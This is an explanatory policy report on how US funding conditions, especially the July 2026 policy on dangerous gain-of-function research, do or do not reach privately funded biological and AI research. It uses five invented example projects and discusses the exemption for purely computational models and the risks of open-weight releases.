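# Oversight of privately funded and privately released AI research, and its conflict with open science

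## Who pays for AI research and how its results are released

The United States government oversees risky research mainly through conditions that researchers and institutions accept in return for public money. Agencies enforce these conditions chiefly by withdrawing the money, and an organisation that takes none is not bound by them. Companies, private institutes and start-ups do a great deal of artificial intelligence (AI) research without public money, including research on models that can design DNA or proteins. They also decide whether to release the results. Publication lets other scientists check and use the work, but it can also give a dangerous method to people who would misuse it, which is why oversight can conflict with open science.

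The rules that can apply to an AI research project depend largely on who paid for the work and how its results were released, if at all.

### Who pays

Business funded 75% of American research and development (R&D) in 2024, or $743 billion out of $993 billion, according to estimates in *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), the National Science Board's biennial report to the president and Congress. The federal government funded 19%, and universities, nonprofit organisations, and state and local governments funded the rest.

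The 2024 figures are uncertain. The National Science Foundation's statistical office, NCSES, which compiles them, explains in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) that the business part is based on what firms expected to spend when they answered the 2023 survey. Some firms had also just stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition of R&D. Still, the gap between 75% and 19% is too wide for a revision of a few percentage points to matter.

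The totals combine different kinds of work. Two-thirds of American R&D is experimental development, the late stage at which firms turn knowledge into products. The federal government is still the largest funder of basic research, in which scientists seek knowledge without a particular application in mind. It provided 40% of the funding in 2024, compared with 34% from business. The National Science Board gives the shares for 2000 as 58% and 19%, so business has closed most of the gap in basic research too.

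Firms spend 99% of their R&D money within the business sector. Federal money pays for only 5% of the R&D that firms carry out, but for 55% of the R&D at universities. According to NCSES, federal funding of business R&D peaked in 1987 at $54 billion (in 2017 dollars) and fell to an estimated $28 billion in 2024, while federal funding of university R&D rose from $15 billion to $46 billion. The conditions that federal agencies attach to research money today apply mostly to universities and the government's own laboratories.

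Universities fund their R&D from several sources. Besides the federal 55%, they cover 26% from their own funds, while nonprofit organisations provide 6% and businesses 5%. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) puts private giving much higher, at $27.0 billion in 2024, or 21% of the support for basic and applied research at universities and nonprofit research organisations. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Alliance leaves out development and includes institutes that are not universities. On either estimate, a federally funded project and a foundation-funded one can easily run in the same department, or under the same professor.

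AI research relies even more on private money. American businesses spent $65 billion on AI R&D in 2023, according to the National Science Board. The clearest evidence about the most advanced work comes from counting models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics, uses a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI. Industry made 87 of the 95 models listed for 2025, or 91.6%, and OpenAI alone made 19. Companies and universities together made five, other kinds of organisation made two, and academia on its own made one.

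This count covers the whole world, and only 50 of the models came from the United States. It records who made each model, which is good but not conclusive evidence of who paid, because a firm can hold a government contract. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for a high number of citations. A model that nobody outside a company has heard of can't meet these criteria, so the list will leave out the kind of research that is hardest to oversee.

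Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) point out in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that private companies have dominated AI since deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks) took over the field, whereas US government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of research by a defence agency. They add that private owners hold almost 94% of the country's computing power for AI. A university that wanted to repeat a leading company's largest experiments would first need to secure enough computing power.

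### How results leave the organisation

Open science is the practice of sharing results, along with the methods and data behind them, in enough detail that other researchers can test them and build on them. Other groups repeat the work, which is called replication, and sometimes get a different answer. Before publication, a journal editor sends the manuscript to specialists who look for errors, a process called peer review, and many more critics examine it afterwards. Scientists worried about the dangers of this openness long before AI. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) traces the question back to the Manhattan Project, whose research led to both nuclear power and the atomic bomb.

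A developer can release some parts of an AI model and withhold others. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, until the model performs well. A model has open weights if anyone may download those numbers, run the model and modify it, though some developers attach licences that forbid commercial use or impose other limits. Outsiders can study how an open-weight model behaves and adapt it to new purposes, but to repeat the training they would also need the training code and data.

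Of the 95 notable models Stanford HAI counts for 2025, 80 were released without their training code and only four with fully open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. Several of the companies with the largest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also stopped disclosing how many parameters a model has, how much data it was trained on or how long training took. Other researchers cannot replicate such a model in the ordinary scientific sense, even if it is widely used.

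Many people use these models because developers now most often release them through an application programming interface, or API. Customers send a request over the internet and get the model's output, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Developers released 45 of the 95 models this way, and unrestricted open weights were the second most common release method.

From the standpoint of oversight, the technical details matter less than who has to agree before the results go out. Three cases cover most of the ground:

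- **Peer-reviewed paper.** The authors submit the work to a journal or conference, and people outside the project read it before it appears.
- **Privately released research.** The developer puts out results, code or a model on its own authority, with no review that a funder or journal requires. A preprint, which is a manuscript that its authors post online without waiting for peer review, belongs here, and so does a file of open weights. API access belongs here too, although the methods behind the model may stay secret.
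- **Unpublished research.** The results, code or model stay inside the organisation that produced them.

A developer may use a new AI model inside its own organisation months before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. This practice, called internal deployment, can include using the model to write software or to help design the next model.

### Research that can do harm

Most AI research raises no special worry about who pays for it or who reads it. The difficult cases are dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but whose results could also be used to cause serious harm. "Dual-use" has an older meaning in export law, where it describes items with both civilian and military applications. Grinbaum and Adomaitis distinguish the two meanings and adopt the one about benefit and harm, which they take from the US National Research Council's 2004 Fink Report. Under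 the report's definition, research is of concern if it could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misuse, or that threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

A definition like this covers almost everything if it is read loosely. Kitchen knives are useful and are also used in a large share of knife crime, yet nobody would hold the manufacturer responsible. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest a narrower test, which counts a technology only if malicious or careless use of it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. The standard example from biology, research on the H5N1 bird flu virus, easily meets this test. In 2012 two groups of scientists reported that they had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. They defended the work as essential to protecting the public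 from a pandemic, but critics said it had created a pandemic risk of its own.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that nothing in the definition confines it to biology, and that it should also cover research on powerful language models. They are right about the wording, but the definition is harder to apply to language models than to virology, where researchers can at least name the virus. As they partly concede, a language model has many uses, and the harm depends heavily on the user and the setting.

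In silico research is done entirely by computation, with no laboratory work on living things or biological materials. Biologists coined the phrase by analogy with in vivo, for work in a living organism, and in vitro, for work in a test tube. A biological AI model is trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, so that it can predict or design biological molecules. It works directly on the sequences, unlike a general-purpose chatbot trained on biology textbooks, which works with language about biology.

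A design from such a model is at first only a string of letters on a computer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), somebody must still make the physical DNA and test it to find out whether the design is useful or dangerous. A project can therefore begin on a computer and end in a laboratory, perhaps one run by another organisation.

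### Five projects on a grid

AI research can be sorted into a grid of nine cells, with three sources of money as rows and three forms of release as columns. The rows are federal grants, private money at an institution that also takes federal money, and private money at an organisation that takes no federal money. The middle row is separate because the rules treat such an institution differently. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires it to look for and report certain dangerous biological research even when a private funder pays, but only encourages an institution with no federal money to set up similar checks.

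Five invented projects will serve as test cases.

**Project A** is a federally funded study at a university virology laboratory. The team wants to know which mutations might help a virus escape existing vaccines, so that vaccine makers can prepare. The team uses a biological AI model to generate possible changes to the virus's genes, then orders the DNA, builds the altered viruses and measures how well antibodies still work against them. The team plans to submit the results to a peer-reviewed journal.

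**Project B** is the same study, with the same people, virus and AI-designed sequences, except that a charitable foundation pays for it. The university still receives federal grants for its other work.

**Project C** belongs to a private research institute that is funded by donations and takes no federal money. Its staff train a model on the genomes of many thousands of species to predict the effects of mutations and write new DNA sequences. The institute has no laboratory and does all the work on computers. When the model is ready, the institute posts a preprint along with the model's weights and code, which anyone can download.

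In **Project D**, a start-up funded by venture capital trains a biological AI model to design proteins for new medicines. The model is the start-up's main asset, so the company keeps it as a trade secret and publishes neither the model nor a description of how it was built. Outsiders may know that the start-up exists and roughly what it hopes to sell.

**Project E** takes place at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The company takes no federal research money. It has finished training a new model but has not released it. Employees already use the model to write code and run experiments, including experiments on ways to train its successor. A separate team is testing how much the model could help someone with dangerous aims in biology or computer hacking. The company does not share the findings with outsiders.

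| Source of money | Peer-reviewed paper | Privately released preprint, code or model | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal grant | A: virus study at a university | | |
| Private money at an institution that also takes federal money | B: the same virus study on foundation money | | |
| Private money only | | C: open-weight genome model | D: start-up's protein model; E: frontier developer's unreleased model |

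The combinations in the empty cells are also possible. University scientists with federal grants often post preprints, for example, and a company can submit its work to a journal.

A project can also move between cells. Project A would spend some months in the middle column if the team posted a preprint while the journal was still reviewing the manuscript. Project C would move left if a journal later accepted the institute's paper, although people would already have downloaded the weights by then. If the start-up in Project D won a federal grant for an unrelated study, its protein model would move up a row even though the model itself hadn't changed. Project E may change columns soonest, on the day the company decides to sell access to its model.

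## Conditions on federal research money: how they work and where they stop

Projects A and B are the same virus study with different funders. The main American rule for this kind of work is the US Government policy for stopping high-risk life-sciences research, issued by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The policy, dated 20 July 2026 and released on 28 July, works entirely through funding conditions. If the study is too dangerous, no federal agency may pay for it, but the university may still carry it out on foundation money if it reports the work to the government once a year.

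### What counts as dangerous

The policy covers two categories of research. The first is research abroad that involves countries, institutions or people on a government list of concern, or that takes place where oversight is inadequate. The second is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which matters more for Projects A and B.

An experiment with a biological agent is DGOF if it could result in "significant negative societal consequences" and if it also seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

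- making the agent's harmful effects worse
- disrupting a useful immune response, or making a vaccine less effective
- making the agent resistant to treatment, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent

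Federal agencies may not fund DGOF research. They may fund potential DGOF research, which could lead to one of the seven outcomes, but only after a government-wide panel has reviewed the project to make sure it is not DGOF research. Under the policy, research is "potential" DGOF research if relevant experts judge that such an outcome has a non-trivial likelihood. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count.

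The policy mostly exempts purely computational research, but the exemption ends when a team proposes to build what the computer designed. Project A's team plans to do that, so the policy applies to the project.

### Project A under review

The principal investigator, the senior scientist on the project, makes the first decision. Before she applies for federal money, she must decide whether the work is DGOF or potential DGOF and attest to her answer in writing. Her team is looking for mutations that help a virus escape vaccines, which is close to the second outcome on the list, so she can't honestly attest that the project is neither.

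She therefore takes the project to her university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five members who know enough life science to judge it and have no conflict of interest. The policy encourages universities to include local residents and members of the existing biosafety committee. She and the committee write an initial risk-benefit analysis before the application goes out. A designated university official then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. The university also attests that the investigator has classified the project correctly, and it shares responsibility if the classification is wrong.

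The application goes to a funding agency, probably the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Agency staff check the attestations and look for dangerous projects that investigators and universities have missed. If the agency is considering Project A for funding, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan can include tighter cybersecurity, restricted access to the laboratory or a warning to journal publishers before the team submits a manuscript. It must also include any changes to the experiments needed to ensure that no DGOF research takes place, since a team can't get permission for prohibited research by promising to do it carefully.

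This is a serious problem for Project A because the team wants to build viruses that escape vaccines, which is arguably a prohibited outcome. Tighter laboratory security would not change that. The team could instead test antibodies against pseudoviruses, particles that carry the surface protein of the virus under study but cannot multiply, though it would then learn less about how the mutations affect the complete virus. It could also defend the original design by citing the benefit for vaccine makers. A footnote to the definition provides for weighing a contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the possible harm, but the policy does not explain how much benefit would be enough.

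The agency sends the documents to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. The funding agencies set up the panel, and officials sit on it alongside subject-matter experts, so it is less separate from the government than its name suggests. Its members' fields are to include microbiology, clinical medicine, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The panel should give its recommendation within 90 calendar days of receiving the documents, "to the extent practicable". Agency heads can ask for an expedited review, limited to 30 days, when the benefits exceed the risks and the research either responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security.

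The funding agency makes the final decision. If it funds Project A, the mitigation plan becomes part of the terms of the award. The university's committee must check at least once a year that the team is following the plan and that the plan is still adequate. The agency must approve any changes to the plan.

The investigator must also monitor the work between these annual checks. If it may have become DGOF, she must halt it immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. This duty applies to every federally funded life-science project, including those that never went to the panel. It could easily arise in virology, because teams often run experiments to find out what a mutation does.

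### Penalties and audits

An agency can suspend, terminate or withhold the funding of a researcher or university that breaks the conditions. It can also bar the offender from federal life-science money for up to five years. The policy lets agencies treat a grant recipient's violation as a violation by that person's employer, so one professor could endanger a whole university's funding.

Universities may also face claims under the False Claims Act. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The falsehood has to be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. Under the policy, every recipient of a life-science award is to confirm that its compliance is material. That would help the government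 in court, although the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label does not prove materiality by itself.

A person makes a false claim under the Act only if they knew of the falsehood, deliberately ignored it or recklessly disregarded it, so an honest mistake does not count. But an investigator can still lose her grant and her eligibility through an honest mistake, such as failing to recognise that her work has unexpectedly become DGOF. For most scientists, losing funding is probably the more realistic threat.

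The review body may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. A negative attestation is an investigator's statement that her project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF. Without audits, an investigator could avoid review by making a false attestation. But the policy sets no minimum, so the review body could comply without auditing any. OSTP and the White House budget office can also inspect the agencies' records of attestations.

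### Project B and the limits of the policy

Most of this process never begins when a foundation funds the research. The investigator isn't applying for federal funds, so she files no attestation for an auditor to select, and the panel has no federal funding decision to advise on.

Because the university receives federal money for other life-science research, it must still evaluate all its proposed and ongoing life-science work against the policy's definitions, whoever pays for it. It must also have a way to find DGOF and potential DGOF research that has no federal funding, and must report that research every year to its main federal life-science funder. The agency treats the report as confidential business information where appropriate and includes what it learns in its own annual report to the White House.

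After that, the policy does little to restrict Project B. The prohibition applies only to federal funding. For research with other funding, the university is "strongly encouraged" to plan how to prevent and stop DGOF work, but it isn't required to stop such work. A foundation could pay for the experiments that NIH may not fund, in the same building and with the same staff. Since the university reports once a year, a short study could be over before any federal agency heard of it.

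One passage might support a stricter reading, because it requires universities to adopt policies for "identifying and addressing" DGOF research across all their life-science work, and an agency could decide that "addressing" includes stopping it. In *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm's advice to clients, Baer (2026) counts this institution-wide reach among the policy's most consequential features. She also notes that agencies have yet to explain what the annual reports must contain, how confidential they will be, and how the duties apply to separately incorporated research foundations and affiliated hospitals.

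Many universities will probably do more than the text requires. Federal agencies fund more than half of university R&D, and a reporting failure on one foundation project could put that money at risk. An administrator might well send Project B to the committee that reviews Project A, or turn down the foundation's money. Federal grants therefore influence research they do not fund, but only as long as the university values the grants more than the project.

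NIH already has another condition of this type. The institutions it supports must follow its biosafety guidelines for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material as a term of award. In an August 2026 draft, open for comment until 19 October, NIH (2026) proposed extending the guidelines to other biohazards, including natural agents that cause disease in people. Each institution would have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance, valid for four years. The draft covers many more experiments than the current guidelines, but it too would apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

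An institution with no federal funding has no duties under the July policy. The government strongly encourages it to set up equivalent oversight and warns that failure to do so "may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracting". The warning could worry a company that hopes to sell a vaccine to the government, but a company with no such plans would lose little by ignoring it. The policy also does not explain how an agency would find out what a company had done or judge whether its oversight was good enough.

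The binding duties apply only to organizations that receive federal money for life-science research, so a firm whose only federal contract is for rocket engines would have none of them. The start-up in Project D would take on these duties if it won a federal life-science grant.

| | Federal money (Project A) | Private money at an institution with federal life-science funding (Project B) | No federal money at the institution |
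|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the definitions | Required | Required | Encouraged |
| Written attestation to a funding agency | Required | None | None |
| Potential DGOF research | Needs review by the government panel | Annual report | Equivalent oversight encouraged |
| DGOF research | Agency may not fund it | Annual report; prevention encouraged | Equivalent oversight encouraged |
| Main sanction | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, False Claims Act | Loss of the institution's federal life-science funding, up to five years' ineligibility | Possible effect on future funding and contracts |

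### Why a grant reaches no further

The policy is a set of grant terms, so it binds only institutions that accept the grant money. A laboratory that never applied has not agreed to the terms, and the agency has no payment to withhold from it. To fine or close such a laboratory, the government would need a law that applied to it directly.

For most biological research, no such law exists. The United States has no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The Federal Select Agent Program is a partial exception, as it controls the possession, use and transfer of listed agents and toxins. According to the July policy itself, stopping all DGOF research would take further legislation.

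It is less clear how far the government can use a grant to control an institution that does take the money. The Supreme Court has not ruled on a case like Project B, but its decisions on spending conditions suggest roughly where the limits are.

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that withheld 5% of highway funds from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. South Dakota, which allowed 19-year-olds to buy weak beer, had challenged the law. Under the majority's test, the spending must serve the general welfare, and the condition must be clear enough for the recipient to know what it is agreeing to. The condition must also relate to the federal interest in the programme and must not violate another part of the Constitution. Finally, the financial pressure must not amount to compulsion, and the majority considered 5% mild. Justice O'Connor dissented,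 arguing that a condition had to concern how the state spent the grant and that the drinking age had too little to do with building highways.

The reporting duty in Project B would probably pass the majority's test. An accident in the foundation-funded laboratory could infect people working on federal projects down the corridor, so the agency has good reason to want to know about one. O'Connor's narrower test would be harder to meet, because the report concerns work that uses no federal money.

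A university might object to the size of the penalty instead. Losing federal life-science money for five years would hurt a large research university much more than the penalty South Dakota faced would have hurt the state. The Court did find compulsion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), where Congress had threatened to withdraw all of states' existing funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. But the reasoning in both cases rests on the independence of the states. A public university might try to use that reasoning, but a private one would have a weaker claim.

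*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned private organisations that received federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad. Congress barred the use of the money to promote prostitution and required each organisation to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. The groups challenged the policy requirement, which would have governed what they said in all their work, including work they paid for themselves. The Supreme Court struck it down under the First Amendment. The majority held that the government may decide which activities to subsidise but may not use the subsidy to control speech outside the programme. It admitted that the line is not always clear, since the government could define a programme broadly enough to take in almost any condition.

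The decision protects speech, and growing a virus is mainly conduct, so a duty to report Project B's experiments looks fairly safe from legal challenge. A ban on publishing their results would be much more vulnerable. One sentence in the policy comes close to such a ban. Under it, research institutions "will avoid public release of information compromising national security" or the safety of research. The sentence directly follows the duties on privately funded work and isn't limited to federal projects. If an agency used it to punish a university for a foundation-funded paper, the university could rely on the 2013 decision.

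The government could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court unanimously upheld a law under which a whole university could lose federal funds if one part of it, such as the law school, denied military recruiters the access it gave other employers. The Court reasoned that Congress could have required that access directly, so it could also require it as a condition of funding. Congress could very probably regulate dangerous virus experiments directly as well. However, Congress wrote the conditions in all these cases, whereas the executive branch wrote the July policy. A university could also argue that no statute gives agencies the power to impose this particular duty.

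### From lists of agents to a list of outcomes

The policy replaces four earlier documents, which grew out of the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu experiments. A 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the research they were already funding. It applied to seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins, so an official could usually tell quickly whether a project was covered. In 2014 a companion policy made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying such research and setting up review committees.

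The 2014 policy applied to privately funded work with the listed agents if the institution received federal life-science money, so the government has had some control over projects like Project B for more than a decade. The Congressional Research Service's statement that policies before 2025 had not covered research without federal funding is therefore slightly too broad. The new policy greatly widens the range of experiments that institutions have to look for.

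The 2017 framework dealt with a narrower danger, the deliberate enhancement of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It called for the funding department to review such research before funding it, and when the health department adopted the framework, a funding pause that had begun in 2014 ended. A policy released in May 2024 combined the two lines of oversight. Universities prepared to apply it from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing the Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace the policy. Two days later NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research.

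The order defined DGOF research in terms of making an infectious agent or toxin more pathogenic or more transmissible, and listed seven outcomes. The July policy drops that narrower definition but keeps the outcomes and widens some of them. For example, the order's list, which NIH's *Implementation Update* reproduces, included increasing the susceptibility of a human population, and the policy adds animals and plants.

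Defining danger by outcome is attractive mainly because it can cover agents that nobody has thought to list, such as a new virus that an AI model designed. The disadvantage is that researchers can no longer tell whether an agent counts as dangerous by looking up its name.

### The dispute over vague wording

The American Society for Microbiology, the field's main professional body, objects that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" and that ending this research would weaken the response to outbreaks. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports this objection and similar ones from infection specialists. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather the government spend money on safer facilities and training. Brenna Doran, another specialist, asks what gap in the existing safeguards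 the new review body is supposed to fill.

Much of the policy's wording supports these critics. It defines "significant negative societal consequences" as an event with "substantially negative" outcomes or effects, which mostly restates the term. It does give examples, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or losses of trade in an important farm commodity. The policy does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates prohibited research from research that an agency may fund after review. Baer expects that drawing this line will often take scientific judgment, and she advises institutions to document the reasons for every classification.

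Bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, show how broad the definition is. Some doctors use them to treat infections that no longer respond to antibiotics, and researchers alter them to attack more strains. Under the policy, a biological agent includes a microorganism that can harm any living organism, including bacteria, and changing a virus's host range is one of the seven outcomes. On a literal reading, only the clause about societal consequences keeps this research out of the DGOF category. Most reviewers would surely apply that clause sensibly, but the investigator has to sign her attestation before she knows how they will apply it.

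An earlier case gives scientists some reason to worry about how officials will use their discretion. Sarah Stanley, who studies tuberculosis at the University of California, Berkeley, says that NIH flagged routine experiments in her laboratory as dangerous gain-of-function research and later terminated them. Her account, reported in the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2025), is one side of the story, and it predates the July policy, whose review process might have prevented the mistake. But under the new rules, officials will have to make the same kind of judgment far more often.

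According to the US Government, the policy should not interfere with basic or applied studies or their publication, and companies may still develop essential medical products. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) defends the policy as the first explicit prohibition on research that can significantly endanger American lives, and presents the independent assessments as part of a comprehensive framework based on risk. These assurances don't help an investigator decide whether a risk is substantial, though they may guide a sympathetic reviewer.

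Some scientists support the government, including the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who calls the policy excellent. He accuses its critics of confusing dangerous gain-of-function research with gain-of-function research in general, which looks at how genetic changes affect microbes. He argues that the controversy was only ever about the dangerous kind. In *Headwinds and harm* (2026), he challenges the critics to name one case in which that kind helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, finds that research on modified pandemic pathogens has advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and cause disease, but that there is no broad agreement on how far this has led directly to practical results. GAO also recommends that the health department tell the public more about how it assesses the risks.

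There is also evidence that the dangerous kind is rare. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) reports that about 20,000 papers in the PubMed database use "gain of function" in their title or abstract, and that a review by Gene Godbold and colleagues found only 15 that describe experiments meeting the federal criteria for dangerous work. Wain-Hobson is therefore right that we learn very little from the label alone. But the review came out before the July policy, so it could not use the policy's definitions. A count of dangerous papers also leaves out projects that turn out to be harmless after an investigator has spent months getting them approved, and the microbiologists' fear of lost time and abandoned projects is mostly about these.

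Vague wording could cause legal trouble for the government too. Under *Dole*, a state must be able to understand a condition when it accepts the money. A public university that lost its grants over a disputed reading of "substantial risk" could argue that it had no fair warning. Clear guidance from the agencies would weaken that argument.

### The deadlines

The policy sets three main deadlines, which Baer converts into calendar dates:

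| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | The government-wide review body, with its charter, procedures and criteria |
| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | Guidance from the funding agencies, and the list of foreign countries, institutions and people of concern |
| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | Review committees, designated officials, internal policies and annual training at institutions; new compliance terms in federal awards |

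The policy sets inconsistent deadlines for the guidance. Its opening section gives departments 180 days to issue it, but a later section gives funding agencies 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's notice to researchers, uses the shorter period. If the agencies meet that deadline, universities will have 60 days after seeing the guidance before they must comply.

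It is unconfirmed whether the government has met the first two deadlines. A newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, describes the policy without mentioning a review body, agency guidance or a list. This is only weak evidence of a delay, because a short summary could easily leave these out. A delay would be consistent with the government's record on the policy itself. The executive order gave OSTP 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

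A delay would matter because the funding suspension under the 2025 order lasts until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review mechanisms exist. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) confirmed in August that projects affected by NIH's 2025 notice were still on hold. A study like Project A would have to wait too. The suspension covers only federally funded research, so a foundation could fund Project B in the meantime.

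## AI models for biology and the exemption of purely computational research

The July policy does not prohibit federally funded research if all the work is done on a computer. The US Government states that purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy", even when scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents. If NIH had funded Project C, the genome model whose weights anyone can download, the policy would not have stopped the institute from training the model or posting it online.

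The exemption ends once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the designed agent in an experiment that would count as DGOF or potential DGOF research, as Project A's does. But Project A's team could split the project and ask NIH to pay only for the design stage. A laboratory that takes no federal money could then build the viruses, and no federal panel would review either stage.

The exemption also does not cover computational research that involves an entity on the government's list of concern.

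The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, but such research is not entirely outside its scope. The policy's definition of life-sciences research includes bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, and universities that receive federal life-science funding must check all their life-science research against the DGOF definition. A computational biologist who applies for a federal grant may therefore have to sign an attestation. She could usually attest truthfully that her project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF, because both categories require research "with a biological agent" and a file of DNA sequences is not an agent in the ordinary sense.

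The drafters recognised that spreading knowledge can cause harm, and their definition of significant negative societal consequences mentions this as an "information hazard". Yet they put no limit on models that could generate dangerous knowledge.

### From voluntary guidance to a monitoring group

The 2024 policy did not bind computational research either, but in section 6.2.2 the US government encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research that could lead to models "directly enabling the design" of a novel biological agent or toxin, or of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. This advice applied regardless of who funded the research. Institutions were to weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead, and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results and datasets responsibly.

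Institutions could ignore this advice without penalty, but some followed it. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), the internal policy of the Van Andel Institute, a private biomedical institute in Michigan, covers how staff should identify purely computational work of this kind. It took effect in January 2025, four months before the federal policy. This single example is little evidence of how many other institutions did the same.

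The July 2026 policy left this advice out. Instead, OSTP is to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, including in silico research. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the group as a new oversight body that will review how the technology is used and developed. That description is generous, because the policy sets no deadline or membership for the group and gives it no power to stop a project and no duty to publish what it learns.

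It is unconfirmed whether the group has met. The Congressional Research Service explained the computational exemption in its overview of 16 November 2026 but did not mention the group. For now, universities have less guidance on reviewing biological AI models than they had in 2024.

An earlier rule, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, dealt with the models themselves. It set a threshold of computing power for AI models, which was lower for those trained mainly on biological sequences (Peppin et al., 2025). The order has since been rescinded.

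### Reasons for the exemption

The policy does not explain why it exempts computation, but there are good reasons to do so, mainly that a design has no effect until somebody builds it. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) finds that AI-enabled design does not replace experimental validation. Many designs will fail in the laboratory, so a government with few expert reviewers might reasonably have them focus on laboratory projects.

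Some evidence indicates that laboratory skill is still a real barrier. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for the security organisation NTI, reports early studies showing that AI does not yet significantly help novices with hands-on laboratory tasks, but helps substantially with computational biology. The review also says that AI systems that write and run their own code have opened computational biology to many more people.

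General-purpose AI may also make specialised models easier to use. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for frontier developers, reports that AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can already do some of the initial work of choosing and operating biological tools. These findings strengthen the case for checks at the laboratory, where the remaining difficulty lies, and cast doubt on any assumption that only trained specialists can use the models.

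The other reason is that the DGOF definition would cover far too much if it applied to computation. Public health scientists use software to predict some of the listed outcomes, such as vaccine escape, in circulating viruses so they can update vaccines in time. If predicting an outcome counted as seeking it, ordinary flu surveillance could need federal review.

The number of models would also be a problem. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) lists 1,196 models released since September 2024. Nearly half are for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, which are common tasks in drug research. Even a short review of each would take a lot of time, most of it spent on models that pose no unusual danger.

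This is a good argument against a broad rule, but a narrow rule could avoid most of the problem. *AIxBio*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, proposes that governance should at a minimum address two harms. AI could make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and it could substantially help someone create new pathogens able to start a pandemic in people, animals or plants. A model for designing cancer drugs would normally raise neither concern. Pannu (2025) suggested another route in testimony to Congress, asking that NIH's revised biosafety rules cover the use of AI to design biological agents and toxins.

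A narrow rule would still need a reliable way to tell which models it covers. The essay *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (2026) argues that researchers lack basic measurements of what these models can do and how quickly they are improving. Without them, a reviewer would have to rely heavily on the developer's description of the model.

### Why release is different

People who build a design from an open-weight model will often face no check at the laboratory stage, though the case for waiting until then assumes they will. Anyone in any country can download the model, and many users will have no connection with a federal agency. Zakaria (2026) points out in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for the research organisation RAND Europe, that developers cannot recall a tool or effectively restrict it after an open release. While a laboratory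 investigator can halt an experiment after a dangerous result, a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a published model cannot remove the copies that others have downloaded, even by taking down the original file.

Zakaria also cites work in which researchers used generative AI models to design complete bacteriophage genomes, made the DNA and obtained viruses that infected and killed *E. coli*. The result shows that a design on a computer can soon become a working virus, although it doesn't show that anyone could do the same with a virus that infects humans.

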